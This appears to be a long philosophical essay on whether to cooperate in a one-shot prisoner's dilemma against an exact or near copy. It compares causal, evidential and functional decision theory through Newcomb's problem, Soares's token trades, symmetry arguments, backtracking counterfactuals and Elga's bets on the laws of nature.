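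Bermúdez's objection is stronger when the opponent is an exact copy, since a player who is certain of a match assigns zero probability to two of the four outcomes. But a perfect predictor raises the same difficulty, because an agent who faces one must also rule out two outcomes: finding the million after taking both boxes, and finding nothing after taking one. The dominance argument succeeds in both problems if she can use impossible outcomes in her reasoning, as Harper maintains, and otherwise fails in both.

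### Whether the predictor is a player

Bermúdez later argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice and Newcomb's problem is a parametric one. In a strategic choice, at least two players choose, and what is rational for each depends partly on what the others do. In a parametric choice, one agent chooses and her environment fixes everything else. He says the predictor in effect knows what the agent will do, does not really make a choice, and has no preferences over the possible outcomes. Woodward likewise says that both prisoners can gain by cooperating, whereas it is unclear what would count as a benefit to the predictor.

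Badici answers that a predictor can be very reliable without knowing what the agent will choose. The predictor also has a choice, because she could predict otherwise and the agent's act does not cause her prediction. If she is trying to predict correctly, she prefers the two outcomes in which she is right.

This last reply doesn't put the predictor in a prisoner's position. A prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other player does, but the best prediction for a predictor who wants to be right depends on what the agent will do. Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some versions of the problem are dilemmas between the agent and the predictor. In those versions, both prefer the agent taking one box as predicted to the agent taking both as predicted. A predictor who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between these outcomes.

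Lewis, though, compares the agent in Newcomb's problem with each prisoner separately, so a single Newcomb problem corresponds to only half of a prisoner's dilemma. His argument therefore does not need the agent and the predictor to be in a dilemma with each other.

The distinction between strategic and parametric choice can still matter because, as Harper pointed out, a player who expects a best reply will defect under EDT too. But a player who already knows that q is 0.9 does not have to work out the near-copy's best reply to predict its choice. She knows as much about that choice as Newcomb's agent knows about a predictor who is right 90% of the time for each choice. If the payoffs also match, she and Newcomb's agent make the same calculation under either theory.

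### Pettit and exploiting the match

A player might accept that the two problems have the same structure but doubt that she can benefit from it. Pettit took a similar position in *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem* (1988). An agent would exploit a Newcomb problem by taking one box because people who do so usually find the million. The equivalent in the dilemma would be to cooperate because the other player will probably do the same.

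A player's resemblance to her opponent gives her a reason to cooperate only if cooperating for that reason is still good evidence that the opponent will cooperate. A stranger may resemble her in most ways without ever having thought of exploiting the resemblance. If she cooperates because they usually choose alike, that pattern may no longer be a good guide to what the stranger will do.

With a known near-copy, the answer depends on whether the match probability q applies to a player who knows about the correlation. If q is 0.9 however she reaches her decision, it still holds when she cooperates in order to exploit the match, and an EDT agent can rely on it. If researchers estimated q from pairs who knew nothing about the correlation, it may not apply to her. The same doubt applies to a predictor whose successes all involved people who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. So if the dilemma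 is harder to exploit, the reason may be that players usually know less about each other than Newcomb's agent knows about the predictor. Telling the player a q that applies to her removes that difference.

### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 1,785 respondents, of whom 714 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with the problem. Among the other 1,071, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave another response. The percentages total slightly more than 100 because a few people endorsed both options. Among respondents who endorsed just one of the two, about 56% favoured two boxes.

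The survey had no question about the prisoner's dilemma. If Lewis is right and the respondents are consistent, they should divide in much the same way over whether to cooperate with a near-copy, provided the stakes are similar and the copy is as reliable as the predictor they had in mind.

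## What is Soares's argument that causal decision theory fails here?

Soares thinks that a player should cooperate with a copy of herself, and that CDT is mistaken because it recommends defecting. He made the case in 2014 on his blog, Minding Our Way, and developed it in papers with Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wants to learn how to build a machine that reasons reliably, and to find the faults in a decision theory before anyone relies on it to build one. His argument applies to any agent who knows that another will choose as she does.

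### The ordinary token trade

In the token trade, one player sits in a red room with a green token and the other sits in a green room with a red token. Each can cash a token of her own room's colour for $200 and one of the other colour for $100. She can keep her token or give it to Soares, who passes it to the other player. Giving counts as cooperating and keeping as defecting. If both give, each receives the token worth $200 to her. If a player keeps her token and receives the other player's, she cashes both for $300.

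Two causal decision theorists keep their tokens and get $100 each. The usual answer, Soares says, is that the game rules out coordination, and that people who can coordinate or who expect to play again do better. He finds this answer unsatisfying, but his argument doesn't depend on rejecting it. He says that failing to cooperate in a one-shot game "is not necessarily a problem", because anyone whose opponent follows CDT should keep her token too. Her opponent will keep his whatever she does, so giving hers away would leave her with nothing.

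### The mirror token trade

In the mirror token trade, Soares clones the player and has her trade with the clone, who is certain to choose as she does. He says she should give her token away, because the clone will then give her its token, which she can't get any other way.

A causal decision theorist still keeps her token. In a sequel, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares imagines her applying the dominance argument to the template used to make both players. She reasons that whether agents made from it give their tokens away or keep them, she does better by keeping hers. Soares objects that she was made from the same template, so she can't choose separately from those agents.

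Because the rooms are different colours, two players could follow the same rule and still choose differently. If the rule were "keep in the red room, give in the green room", one player would get $300 and the other nothing. This is why the program that Soares offers in place of the clone is deterministic and can't tell red from green. Both runs of the program get the same input because it can't see the colours, and they produce the same output because it is deterministic. If the program instead gave its token with probability one half, using separate random numbers in each run, the two runs would match only half the time.

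Soares asks the reader to write this program, which makes the problem too easy if we take it literally. The programmer causes the behavior of both runs, so even a causal decision theorist would write a program that gives its token away. The disputed choice is the one each run makes later, when both have started and neither can affect the other.

### The argument in numbered steps

Soares argues that CDT fails because of how it handles the question "what if I did this instead?" When a causal decision theorist evaluates an option by intervening on her own decision, she leaves the probability of the copy's decision unchanged, even though the two decisions are necessarily equal. Soares says that the decisions are connected logically but not causally, and that CDT leaves out the logical connection.

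His argument can be set out like this:

1. The player and her copy must make the same choice.
2. CDT compares the player's acts by varying her choice while holding the copy's choice fixed.
3. This comparison uses outcomes in which the two choose differently, and those outcomes cannot occur.
4. A sound method would compare only outcomes that can occur.
5. Among the outcomes that can occur, the player gets 200 if she cooperates and 100 if she defects.
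6. So CDT ranks the two acts wrongly.

Step 5 is necessary because an unsound method can still give the right answer by luck.

A causal decision theorist who is sure she will defect against an exact copy correctly expects to get 100. She values cooperating at 0 because she imagines that the copy would still defect, and this is the only impossible outcome in her reasoning. If she makes a mistake, it is about what she would have got by cooperating.

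### Earning less, and programming an agent

Soares makes two other claims that are easy to confuse with the numbered argument, but someone can accept both and still reject that argument. The first is that CDT agents earn less than they could. Lewis agreed that people who take both of Newcomb's boxes end up poorer, but he still thought them rational. The second claim, which Soares makes with Fallenstein, is that a programmer whose agent will play against its own copy should not have the agent follow CDT. A causal decision theorist can agree, since writing the program causes both copies to act as they do.

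The numbered argument is about how one player should compare her own two acts. It doesn't compare the earnings of people with different theories, so it isn't affected by an objection from a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Soares reposted the essay from Minding Our Way. The commenter suggests, perhaps rightly, that comparing earnings is unfair because the players are in different situations. A follower of CDT who meets her copy plays against a defector, while a follower of a theory that cooperates plays against a cooperator.

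### Comparing only what can occur

Step 4 is the most controversial. Another LessWrong commenter accepts it and proposes repairing CDT by removing the mismatched outcomes from the table before applying the theory, just as a chess program searches only legal moves. The player would then cooperate, but Harper considers this step invalid.

Others reply that a deterministic program in a deterministic world has only one possible outcome. If the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as a mismatch. Removing every impossible outcome would then leave only one, with nothing to compare it to.

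Yudkowsky and Soares face this serious difficulty in their own theory. They note that if a decision function yields "cooperate" for a certain input, it must do so by logical necessity, just as a sum has only one answer. Asking what would happen if it yielded "defect" therefore means reasoning from a logical impossibility, and they admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. They also concede that the hypothetical situations in both theories contain impossibilities. "The only difference is a practical one", they write, namely that agents who follow their theory get rich.

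If both theories use impossible outcomes, CDT's use of them isn't enough to show that it is wrong. And if the difference is that one theory's followers get rich, the objection that CDT uses faulty hypotheticals still depends on the claim about earnings.

A weaker version of step 4 would distinguish the two. A sound method might let the player suppose that she does something she won't in fact do, but require her to suppose that the copy makes the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein similarly say that when an agent imagines selecting an act, she should imagine every instance of her decision process selecting it. The player may then consider mutual cooperation even if both players will defect, but not an outcome in which their choices differ.

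But Soares doesn't want agents to preserve every connection they know about. In the version of the palm story where a bold temperament leads people both to have surgery and to do well in life, surgery is a reliable sign of a good destiny. Soares would still tell the client not to pay for it, so he needs a way to distinguish her situation from that of a player facing a copy.

### The two calculators

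Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with two calculators that both add 6,288 and 1,048. The calculators may differ in design and sit on opposite sides of the globe, but if both work properly, they show 7,336. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also agree despite having no shared history, because both would be computing the same function.

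A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a player should treat her copy's choice like the answer on the other calculator, while the client should treat her destiny more like that calculator's colour. Because of her temperament, surgery and a good destiny go together more reliably than the calculators' colours do, but her destiny doesn't depend on any calculation of what she will decide.

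The analogy makes logical dependence clear, but it is less clear that a player should preserve this dependence when she imagines acting differently. Suppose someone asks what the Tokyo calculator would have shown if the Paris one had shown 7,337. The natural answer is 7,336, since the Paris calculator would have had a fault. Both displays would change only if the sum had a different answer. When a causal decision theorist imagines cooperating, she imagines something like the fault, a change in one player that leaves the other unchanged. Soares wants her to imagine something like a different answer to the sum, so he needs a further reason to think she should imagine this when deciding what to do.

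### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares make their argument against CDT in a section of their paper called "Diagnosing CDT: Impossible Interventions". They imagine Carl, a follower of CDT who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. If someone asks what would have happened had he taken one box, he says that he would have left with nothing. He is describing a situation in which a perfect predictor gets the very decision he is considering wrong. A player who defects against an exact copy likewise says that cooperating would have got her nothing, although an exact copy never defects against a cooperator.

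Yudkowsky and Soares say that Carl really would have found the million, because the box would have been full if CDT were the sort of theory whose followers predictably take one box. But the question was what would have happened if Carl had acted differently, not if CDT had given different advice. A causal decision theorist can agree that she and her copy would each have got 200 if CDT recommended cooperating, and still say that, given what the copy did, cooperating would have left her 100 worse off.

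Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger example in Death in Damascus. The man knows that Death has perfectly predicted where he will be, so he expects to die wherever he goes. Someone offers to sell him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin choose the city, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he won't buy it if he follows CDT. He evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of his own, so he thinks he already has about an even chance and the coin seems useless. They call this "wildly irrational" and note that the philosopher Arif Ahmed had raised similar concerns.

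Refusing to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of survival is hard to defend. The man has no false beliefs, since he fully expects to die without the coin. He goes wrong because he bases his choice on hypotheticals that conflict with his beliefs.

The example is weaker support for cooperating with a copy, because the choice to defect is stable, unlike the man's choice of city. A causal decision theorist could change how her theory handles unstable choices, so that the man buys the coin, without changing its advice to defect against a copy.

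### From a copy to a near-copy

Step 1 of the argument is false for a near-copy, which might not match the player's choice. Soares and Fallenstein address this in the footnote where they call it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice as the player 90% of the time. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting.

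They don't say how the original argument should change. Because mismatches can now occur, the objection has to be that CDT gives them the wrong probabilities, rather than that it considers impossible outcomes. For example, a CDT player who is sure she will defect evaluates cooperating as if the near-copy had a 90% chance of defecting, although only 10% of players who cooperate meet a defector. But a rule that uses the probabilities conditional on each act is EDT, which Soares also rejects.

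Soares suggests another approach in *Notes on can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He proposes splitting a problem with an imperfect predictor into two cases, one in which the predictor reasons correctly and another in which it doesn't. He says the rival theories agree about how to combine the cases, so they can disagree only about what to do within one of them.

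Suppose a near-copy has an 80% chance of running the player's decision procedure correctly and a 20% chance of choosing by coin toss. It then matches her choice with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The table shows the calculation for the token game, assuming Soares is right about exact copies.

| Case | Probability | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The near-copy runs the same procedure | 0.8 | 200 | 100 |
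| The near-copy tosses a coin | 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| Both cases combined | | 180 | 120 |

The totals are the same as under EDT. A causal decision theorist objects only to the first row, because she thinks defecting is better by 100 there as well. If she agreed to cooperate with exact copies, she would have to cooperate with this near-copy too. Soares says he has jotted down what looks to him like a proof of the general result that anyone who disagrees with his kind of theory must disagree about perfect predictors, though he hasn't checked it by machine.

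Carlsmith doubted that a predictor who is right a certain percentage of the time is always equivalent to one who is sometimes infallible and sometimes guessing. Soares agreed that they aren't always equivalent, but said they are in most simple problems, where it matters whether the predictor was right but not why.

With a near-copy, EDT requires only the match probability q, but Soares's argument also depends on why the players match. Two people might match 90% of the time because they reason in the same way, and dividing the problem into cases works well for them. Or they might share a temperament that settles what each will do before any reasoning begins. The near-copy's choice then resembles the destiny in the palm story, so on Soares's principles the player should apparently ignore the correlation and defect. Soares and Fallenstein's footnote doesn't say why their opponent matches 90%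 of the time.

His argument requires less than the cloning story suggests in another respect. According to the notes to Carlsmith, rational cooperation in a one-shot dilemma needs a second instance of the player's decision procedure, which is much smaller than her whole mind. Two people who face a simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. If each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, they would probably draw different things, because that task depends on much more of what differs between them.

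Soares adds that when people are still undecided between decision theories, their choice depends on more things about them, including their personalities and the arguments they have just heard. They therefore share their decision procedure with fewer people. A stranger who has settled on the same simple rule as the player may be a better near-copy for this purpose than a twin who is still undecided.

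### Are copies too rare to matter?

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that CDT's advice about clones and perfect predictors matters even though nobody has ever met either, because partial knowledge of how someone will decide is enough to cause trouble for CDT, and people have such knowledge all the time. They form impressions of each other at first sight, read facial expressions that are difficult to control, and like to get to know someone before hiring her or moving in with her. When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each according to how he expected them to decide.

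His main example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy doesn't get the job, and if she acts boldly the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interview has started, acting timidly is never worse and may save her $10, so a causal decision theorist acts timidly. But people who are going to act timidly come across as shy, so she doesn't get the job.

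Soares assumes that a candidate's demeanour always reveals how she will act, but the theories would disagree even if the link were much weaker. If her demeanour matches her behaviour with probability q, EDT recommends acting boldly once q exceeds about 0.500025.

Soares calls a problem Newcomblike if other people act on information that correlates with what the agent will do and would have been different if she were going to act differently. He concedes that CDT often handles such problems well, because what the other people know has too little effect on the payoffs. People also care about honour, fairness and their reputations, which changes the payoffs and can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to behave well. So Newcomblike problems may be the norm even if CDT doesn't usually give bad advice.

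Some LessWrong readers thought Soares had overstated his case. One commented on the original essay that mind-reading is uncommon in real life and that CDT solves every problem without it. Another commented on *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that his definition was far too general, because correlation alone is not enough. The second reader's example was the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. A person's smoking is then evidence that she will get cancer, but she can't avoid cancer by quitting. Soares's definition now requires that the signals would change with the person's decision, but he still has to show that everyday signals meet this condition.

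An agent's final choice may often not match the intention that others saw in him earlier. One reader considers a stranded traveller whose rescuer can tell from his face that he intends to pay for the lift. When they reach town, the traveller hears a new argument for not paying, and he could act on it without changing what his face had shown. Another reader suggests that an agent who deals with other intelligent agents may need only a better model of reputations and dispositions, not a new decision theory.

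*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly argues that the decision rules rarely give different answers, and that when they do, people can often handle the case by changing other parts of the problem description. In the interview, for example, a candidate who would value their pride in having spoken up at more than $10 has a reason under CDT to be bold.

Soares's everyday examples also differ from the prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy. An interviewer who can tell that a candidate will be timid has information about her, but is not running her decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein describe a closer case, in which an artificial agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

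Even if copies are rare, that would be a weak defence of CDT as a theory of rational choice. In the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz says it isn't important whether Newcomb problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve. Soares and Fallenstein also defend using edge cases, because they want a formal account of what makes a decision the best one available. If CDT recommends the wrong choice against a copy, it is wrong even if nobody ever meets one, although the mistake would then do little harm.

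### Which step each reply denies

The rarity objection and the reply that the dilemma rewards irrational people are both compatible with all of the numbered steps. The first concerns only how much the steps matter, and the second responds to the claim that CDT agents earn less. Someone who objects that real players are never exactly alike is denying step 1, that the two choices must match. Dividing the problem into cases answers this objection if the players share a decision procedure, but not if they only share a temperament.

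A few philosophers would question step 2, that CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. Schwarz mentions Huw Price, who claimed in 1992 that anyone who believes the contents of Newcomb's opaque box depend evidentially on her choice must also believe they depend on it causally. If the same is true of a copy, the player should believe her choice affects the copy's, and she should then cooperate even by CDT.

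Most defenders of CDT, including Lewis and Harper, accept that the choices will match and that CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. They reject step 4, which says that a sound method would compare only outcomes that can occur, because they think the player should judge each act by the difference it would make, whatever the copy does.

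## If the copy will do what I do, can I choose for both of us?

The simplest argument for cooperating with a copy is the symmetry argument. The player and her copy will make the same choice, so only two outcomes can occur: mutual cooperation, which pays her 200, and mutual defection, which pays her 100. She prefers 200, so she should cooperate. Soares uses the same facts to criticise how CDT compares acts, whereas the symmetry argument directly concludes what the player should do. It assumes that she can pick either matching outcome, as if she were choosing for both players.

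The player and her copy share a plan, which can include tossing a coin. If both cooperate with probability c, using separate coins, each can expect 100 + 100c in the token game, so they do best when c is 1. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the same result for its own version, where the payoffs are years in prison. With Harper's payoffs of 10, 3, 2 and 0, however, the symmetry argument supports randomising. Two copies who are certain to cooperate get 3 each, but if both cooperate with probability 0.6, each can expect 3.8, because a lone defector gets 10.

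### From rational strangers to software twins

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit defended similar reasoning about Newcomb's problem in 1972. They accepted that the agent's choice does not cause the prediction, but thought she could do no better than act as if it did and take one box.

The philosopher Lawrence Davis applied the symmetry argument to the prisoner's dilemma in 1977 and defended it again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he tried to show that under certain conditions it is rational to cooperate even in a game played only once. His players make the same choice because both are rational and know this about each other, so whatever is rational for one is rational for the other. Neither has to be a copy, so the argument implies that rational strangers should cooperate too.

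The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument to groups in magazine columns from 1983, reprinted in *Sanity and Survival* (1985). He called a player "superrational" if she assumes that others like her will reach the same answer, and therefore gives the answer that is best if everyone gives it. He also tried the dilemma on twenty acquaintances. Each made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid $3 apiece for mutual cooperation, $1 apiece for mutual defection, and $5 to a lone defector and nothing to a lone cooperator. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Everyone would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated. So people can think carefully about the same problem and still choose differently.

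In his 1991 paper *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he meets a double who mirrors his every movement. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double does the same in the other half of the universe. Leslie admits that he doesn't cause the second death, since his double throws the second stone, but he can make sure it happens by throwing his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it works as well as causing for getting things done. He also thinks his throw is more than evidence of the second death, because if he were to throw, his double would too.

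Leslie then imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer model of himself that has copied even his strangest gestures. If both stay silent, he gains a million minutes of freedom, and if both confess, he gains a thousand. If only he confesses, he gets both sums, and if only the model does, he gets nothing. Leslie would stay silent.

Leslie explains why he rejects the dominance argument by replacing the computer with an actor who tries to imitate him and occasionally fails. A table of the four outcomes would still show that confessing is better whatever the actor does. But anyone who confessed for that reason would almost always cause the actor to confess too, and would lose nearly a million minutes. He thinks the argument is equally misleading when one player quasi-causes the other's choice.

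In the 2021 essay on which Soares commented, Carlsmith gives an example that doesn't need a strange universe. Two runs of the same deterministic program are far apart and receive the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Each also has a whiteboard, and whatever one run writes on its board, the other will write too. To get certain words onto the distant board, a run only has to write them on its own. Carlsmith thinks this is a real kind of control and is relevant to a player's decision.

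Carlsmith argues that people in a deterministic world can still decide what to do next, even though the past settles the future. This is his reply to the objection that the program settled both choices long before either run made them. If people can choose freely in such a world, he thinks, they can in some sense choose what their copies do, and even which of two things the past was leading to.

### Predicting the copy and influencing it

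A causal decision theorist can agree with Leslie and Carlsmith about what will happen, but she denies that the player has any power over the copy. Leslie himself mentions an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in which lamb fetches the same price at two auctions because the relation between supply and demand is the same at both. Someone who knows this can predict one price from the other, but a farmer who gives his lamb away at one auction doesn't lower the price at the other.

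A player who knows that the two choices will match can infer the copy's choice from her own, or her own from the copy's. The match supports both inferences equally well, so it doesn't show that her choice controls the copy's any more than it shows that the copy's controls hers.

Leslie accepts that quasi-causing works in both directions, so his double also quasi-causes him to throw his stone. Carlsmith says that each twin is the other's puppet or, more accurately, that neither is. A puppeteer moves a puppet without being moved by it. If neither twin is a puppet, "choosing for both" can only mean that each makes its own choice and the two choices agree.

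The example of the actor doesn't show that CDT misuses dominance. Dominance applies only when the player has no influence over the other's act, and a player does influence an actor who imitates her. A causal decision theorist would therefore stay silent against the actor, as Leslie would. Leslie still has to show that quasi-causing should count in the same way as causing. He argues that it guarantees results just as reliably, but a causal decision theorist doesn't think reliability is enough.

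Carlsmith's point about determinism works better against people who say the player can't control the copy's choice because earlier events have already settled it. In a deterministic world, earlier events have settled her own choice too. But CDT doesn't rely on the premise that a choice settled by earlier events is beyond her control. CDT evaluates her act by what it would cause, and it causes things in her own future but nothing in the copy's room.

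Game theorists have a further objection. In *Why all the fuss?*, the economist Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to answer naughty behaviour with "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He thinks her question goes wrong for the same reason as Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow, and he uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. Elsewhere, Binmore says that the psychologist Anatole Rapoport "invented the Symmetry Fallacy", Binmore's name for the argument that it is rational to cooperate in the one-shot game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a longer rebuttal that Binmore published in 1994.

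The version about rational strangers shows a fallacy most clearly. Suppose we know only that both players will do whatever is rational. If defecting is rational, both will defect, which fits the premise. To find out whether defecting is rational, a player has to ask what would happen if she cooperated instead. If defecting is rational, her cooperating would be irrational, and the other player, who is still rational, would defect. So the premise guarantees a match only if she makes the rational choice, and she can't assume a match for both of her options before she knows which one is rational.

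This objection has less force against an exact copy. Two runs of the same program match whether or not the program is rational, so an irrational program that cooperates will meet another that cooperates. Because the match holds for either choice, the argument about copies is stronger than Davis's argument about rational strangers, but the causal objection applies to both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions experiments in which real twins played the prisoner's dilemma. The twins cooperated more often than strangers did, but there seems to be no suggestion that the symmetry argument was the reason. They may have cared more about each other.

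### Deleting the impossible outcomes

In response to the Minding Our Way essay, a LessWrong reader proposed deleting mismatches before applying CDT and compared them to illegal moves in chess. The comparison is imperfect. A chess player can tell from the rules which moves are legal before she has any idea which one she will choose. In the mirror token trade, giving and keeping are both legal for each player, so a mismatch combines two legal moves. The player can rule it out only by using what she knows about how her decision and the copy's are connected.

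Another reader similarly objects that a player applying CDT "with pruning" needs a rule for which outcomes to prune, and that in this game the rule would have to identify the logical connection that Soares says CDT leaves out. Pruning therefore doesn't avoid the need for a new theory.

CDT also has no clear way to use the shortened table. Suppose the player thinks that the copy is as likely to cooperate as to defect. To evaluate cooperating, she would normally multiply 200 and 0 each by one half and add the results. If she deletes the 0, half of the probability has no outcome. To get the intended value of 200, she has to move all of the probability to mutual cooperation. But this is the same as using the probability that the copy cooperates given that she does, which is how EDT evaluates cooperating.

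The deletion can also give results that Soares would reject. The palm story with the bold temperament becomes an example if everyone who has surgery has a good destiny and everyone who declines it has a bad one. The client then deletes the outcomes that never occur, compares $90 with surgery to $10 without, and has the surgery, even though it has no effect on anyone's destiny.

As the second reader points out, a player may be able to show only that an outcome is very improbable. If a near-copy matches her choice with probability 0.9999, all four outcomes are possible, so she cannot delete any of them. She would then defect, although she would cooperate if the probability were exactly 1. It is hard to believe that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mismatch should change her choice, especially as it barely changes her expected payoff.

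One objection is that a deterministic world leaves only one possible outcome. The natural response is that "possible" should mean possible as far as the player can tell, but what she can tell depends on how long she thinks. One reader worries that an agent could harm itself by deleting outcomes too eagerly. Suppose a program concludes early that it will defect, and therefore deletes both outcomes in which it cooperates. Only defecting remains, so the program defects, which makes its conclusion true and leaves it worse off than if it had deleted less.

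### "If I had cooperated, my copy would have too"

Suppose the player and her copy have both defected, and she wonders what would have happened if she had cooperated. Carlsmith and Leslie would say the copy would have cooperated too, while Lewis would say it would still have defected. Both answers can be correct, because people use "if" in more than one way.

In his 1979 paper *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis discusses a story in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so it seems that if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help. The second line of thought backtracks, since it goes from a change in what Jim does today back to a change in what happened yesterday.

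Lewis thought that people normally don't backtrack. They hold the past fixed until just before the act and imagine a small, local change that leads to it. In a deterministic world this change would break the actual laws of nature, so Lewis called it a small miracle. After the miracle, everything follows the laws again. If the player imagines cooperating in this way, a few neurons fire differently in her head, but nothing changes in the copy's room. The copy still defects, so the player gets nothing.

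A backtracker keeps the laws fixed and changes the past instead. On this reading, if the player had cooperated, the person or program she and her copy came from must have been disposed to cooperate, so the copy would have cooperated and she would have got 200. In 1981 the philosopher Terence Horgan defended this reading for Newcomb's problem. He argued that the agent should consider what would happen if the predictor were still right, and so should take one box. A few years later he called the dispute a stalemate.

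A third possibility changes the past without changing the shared origin. Perhaps a stray particle hit the player's brain after the copying and led her to cooperate. The particle would have had earlier causes of its own, but they need not have affected the copy.

| What is different if she cooperates | Laws of nature | Shared origin | Copy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small miracle in her brain | Broken | Same | Defects |
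| The origin of both players | Kept | Different | Cooperates |
| A stray particle that reaches only her | Kept | Same | Defects |

The particle breaks no laws, but it gives the players different inputs, so someone who insists that they are perfect copies with identical inputs can't appeal to the particle. Logic alone doesn't help her choose either. Supposing that a program cooperates when it in fact defects is contradictory, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares admit in FDT. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so she can prove both that the copy would have cooperated and that it would have defected.

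The story about Jim shows why backtracking can be a poor guide to action. Jack is furious, and it would be foolish for Jim to ask him for help in the hope that there had been no quarrel. But Jim knows about the quarrel, whereas the player doesn't know what her copy will do. A defender of the symmetry argument can say that backtracking is appropriate only when it doesn't conflict with what the agent already knows.

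This restriction still allows more than Leslie wants. He says that an agent can quasi-cause behaviour that resembles her own, but not the shared factors behind it. If a gene makes people both smoke and develop a disease, a smoker doesn't quasi-cause her identical twin to have the gene or the disease. But if Leslie keeps the laws fixed and asks what would have happened had he thrown a stone, his double throws one only because some shared factor in their past was different. Leslie needs a separate reason to count the change in the double's act, but not the change in the shared factor, as a result of his choice, and his reading of "if" doesn't provide one.

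### Betting on the past and on the laws of nature

A causal decision theorist who faces a copy can always imagine a change that affects only her. Some recent arguments against causal decision theory rule this out by making the prize depend on the state of the whole universe.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple example in which a customer chooses between a red voucher and a blue one. Dave pays $5 for a red voucher. He also pays $10 for a voucher of either colour if the state of every particle in the universe yesterday was going to cause the customer to choose blue, and $1 otherwise.

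| | Yesterday's state leads to blue | Yesterday's state leads to red |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses blue** | $10 | $1 |
| **Chooses red** | $15 | $6 |

Dave offers a customer a choice between a red voucher and a blue one. The red voucher is worth $5 more whatever the state of the world was yesterday, so CDT recommends it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who chooses red gets $6 and everyone who chooses blue gets $10. The customer can't imagine a particle that changes only her choice, because Dave's offer depends on every particle.

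The philosophers Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Adam Elga, in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), turn this sort of case into a dilemma for CDT, which Fusco sets out in detail. An agent is 99% confident in a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. She considers two bets, and in each she either raises her hand or keeps it down. (The sums and the 99% here are only for illustration.)

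- **The law bet.** If she raises her hand, she wins $100 if the theory is true. If she keeps it down, she wins $100 if the theory is false.
- **The history bet.** She wins $1,000,000 if the universe began in a state from which, according to the theory, she will raise her hand. She gets another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

Raising her hand seems obviously right in the law bet, since she is almost sure the theory is true. In the history bet, a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down, because she can't affect how the universe began and keeping it down gets her an extra $1,000 however it began. The history bet is a Newcomb problem with the universe's initial state in place of the predictor.

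The initial state is "favourable" if it wins the million. If the theory is true, she can't keep her hand down after a favourable initial state or raise it after an unfavourable one. Elga assumes that she gives these two combinations zero probability, even when she considers what an act would cause. She then has to decide what to hold fixed.

Suppose she keeps her 99% confidence in the theory whichever act she imagines. If she imagines raising her hand, she gives a favourable start a probability of at least 99%, so the history bet is worth at least $990,000. If she imagines keeping it down, she gives a favourable start a probability of at most 1%, so the bet is worth at most $11,000. She should therefore raise her hand, which is what EDT recommends and what a causal decision theorist wanted to avoid.

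Suppose instead that she holds the past fixed and thinks a favourable start is as likely as not. If she imagines raising her hand, the theory can be true only if the start was favourable, so her chance of winning the law bet is at most one half. If she imagines keeping it down, the theory must be false if the start was favourable, so her chance of winning is at least one half. So she has no reason to bet on the theory, even though she is almost certain it is true.

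Elga's proof shows that no compromise will work, because no single set of probabilities can give her both preferences. Let a be the probability that the theory is true and the start favourable if she imagines raising her hand. Let d be the probability of a favourable start if she imagines keeping her hand down. To prefer raising her hand in the law bet, she needs a to be greater than d, but to prefer keeping it down in the history bet however small the extra prize is, she needs a to be no greater than d.

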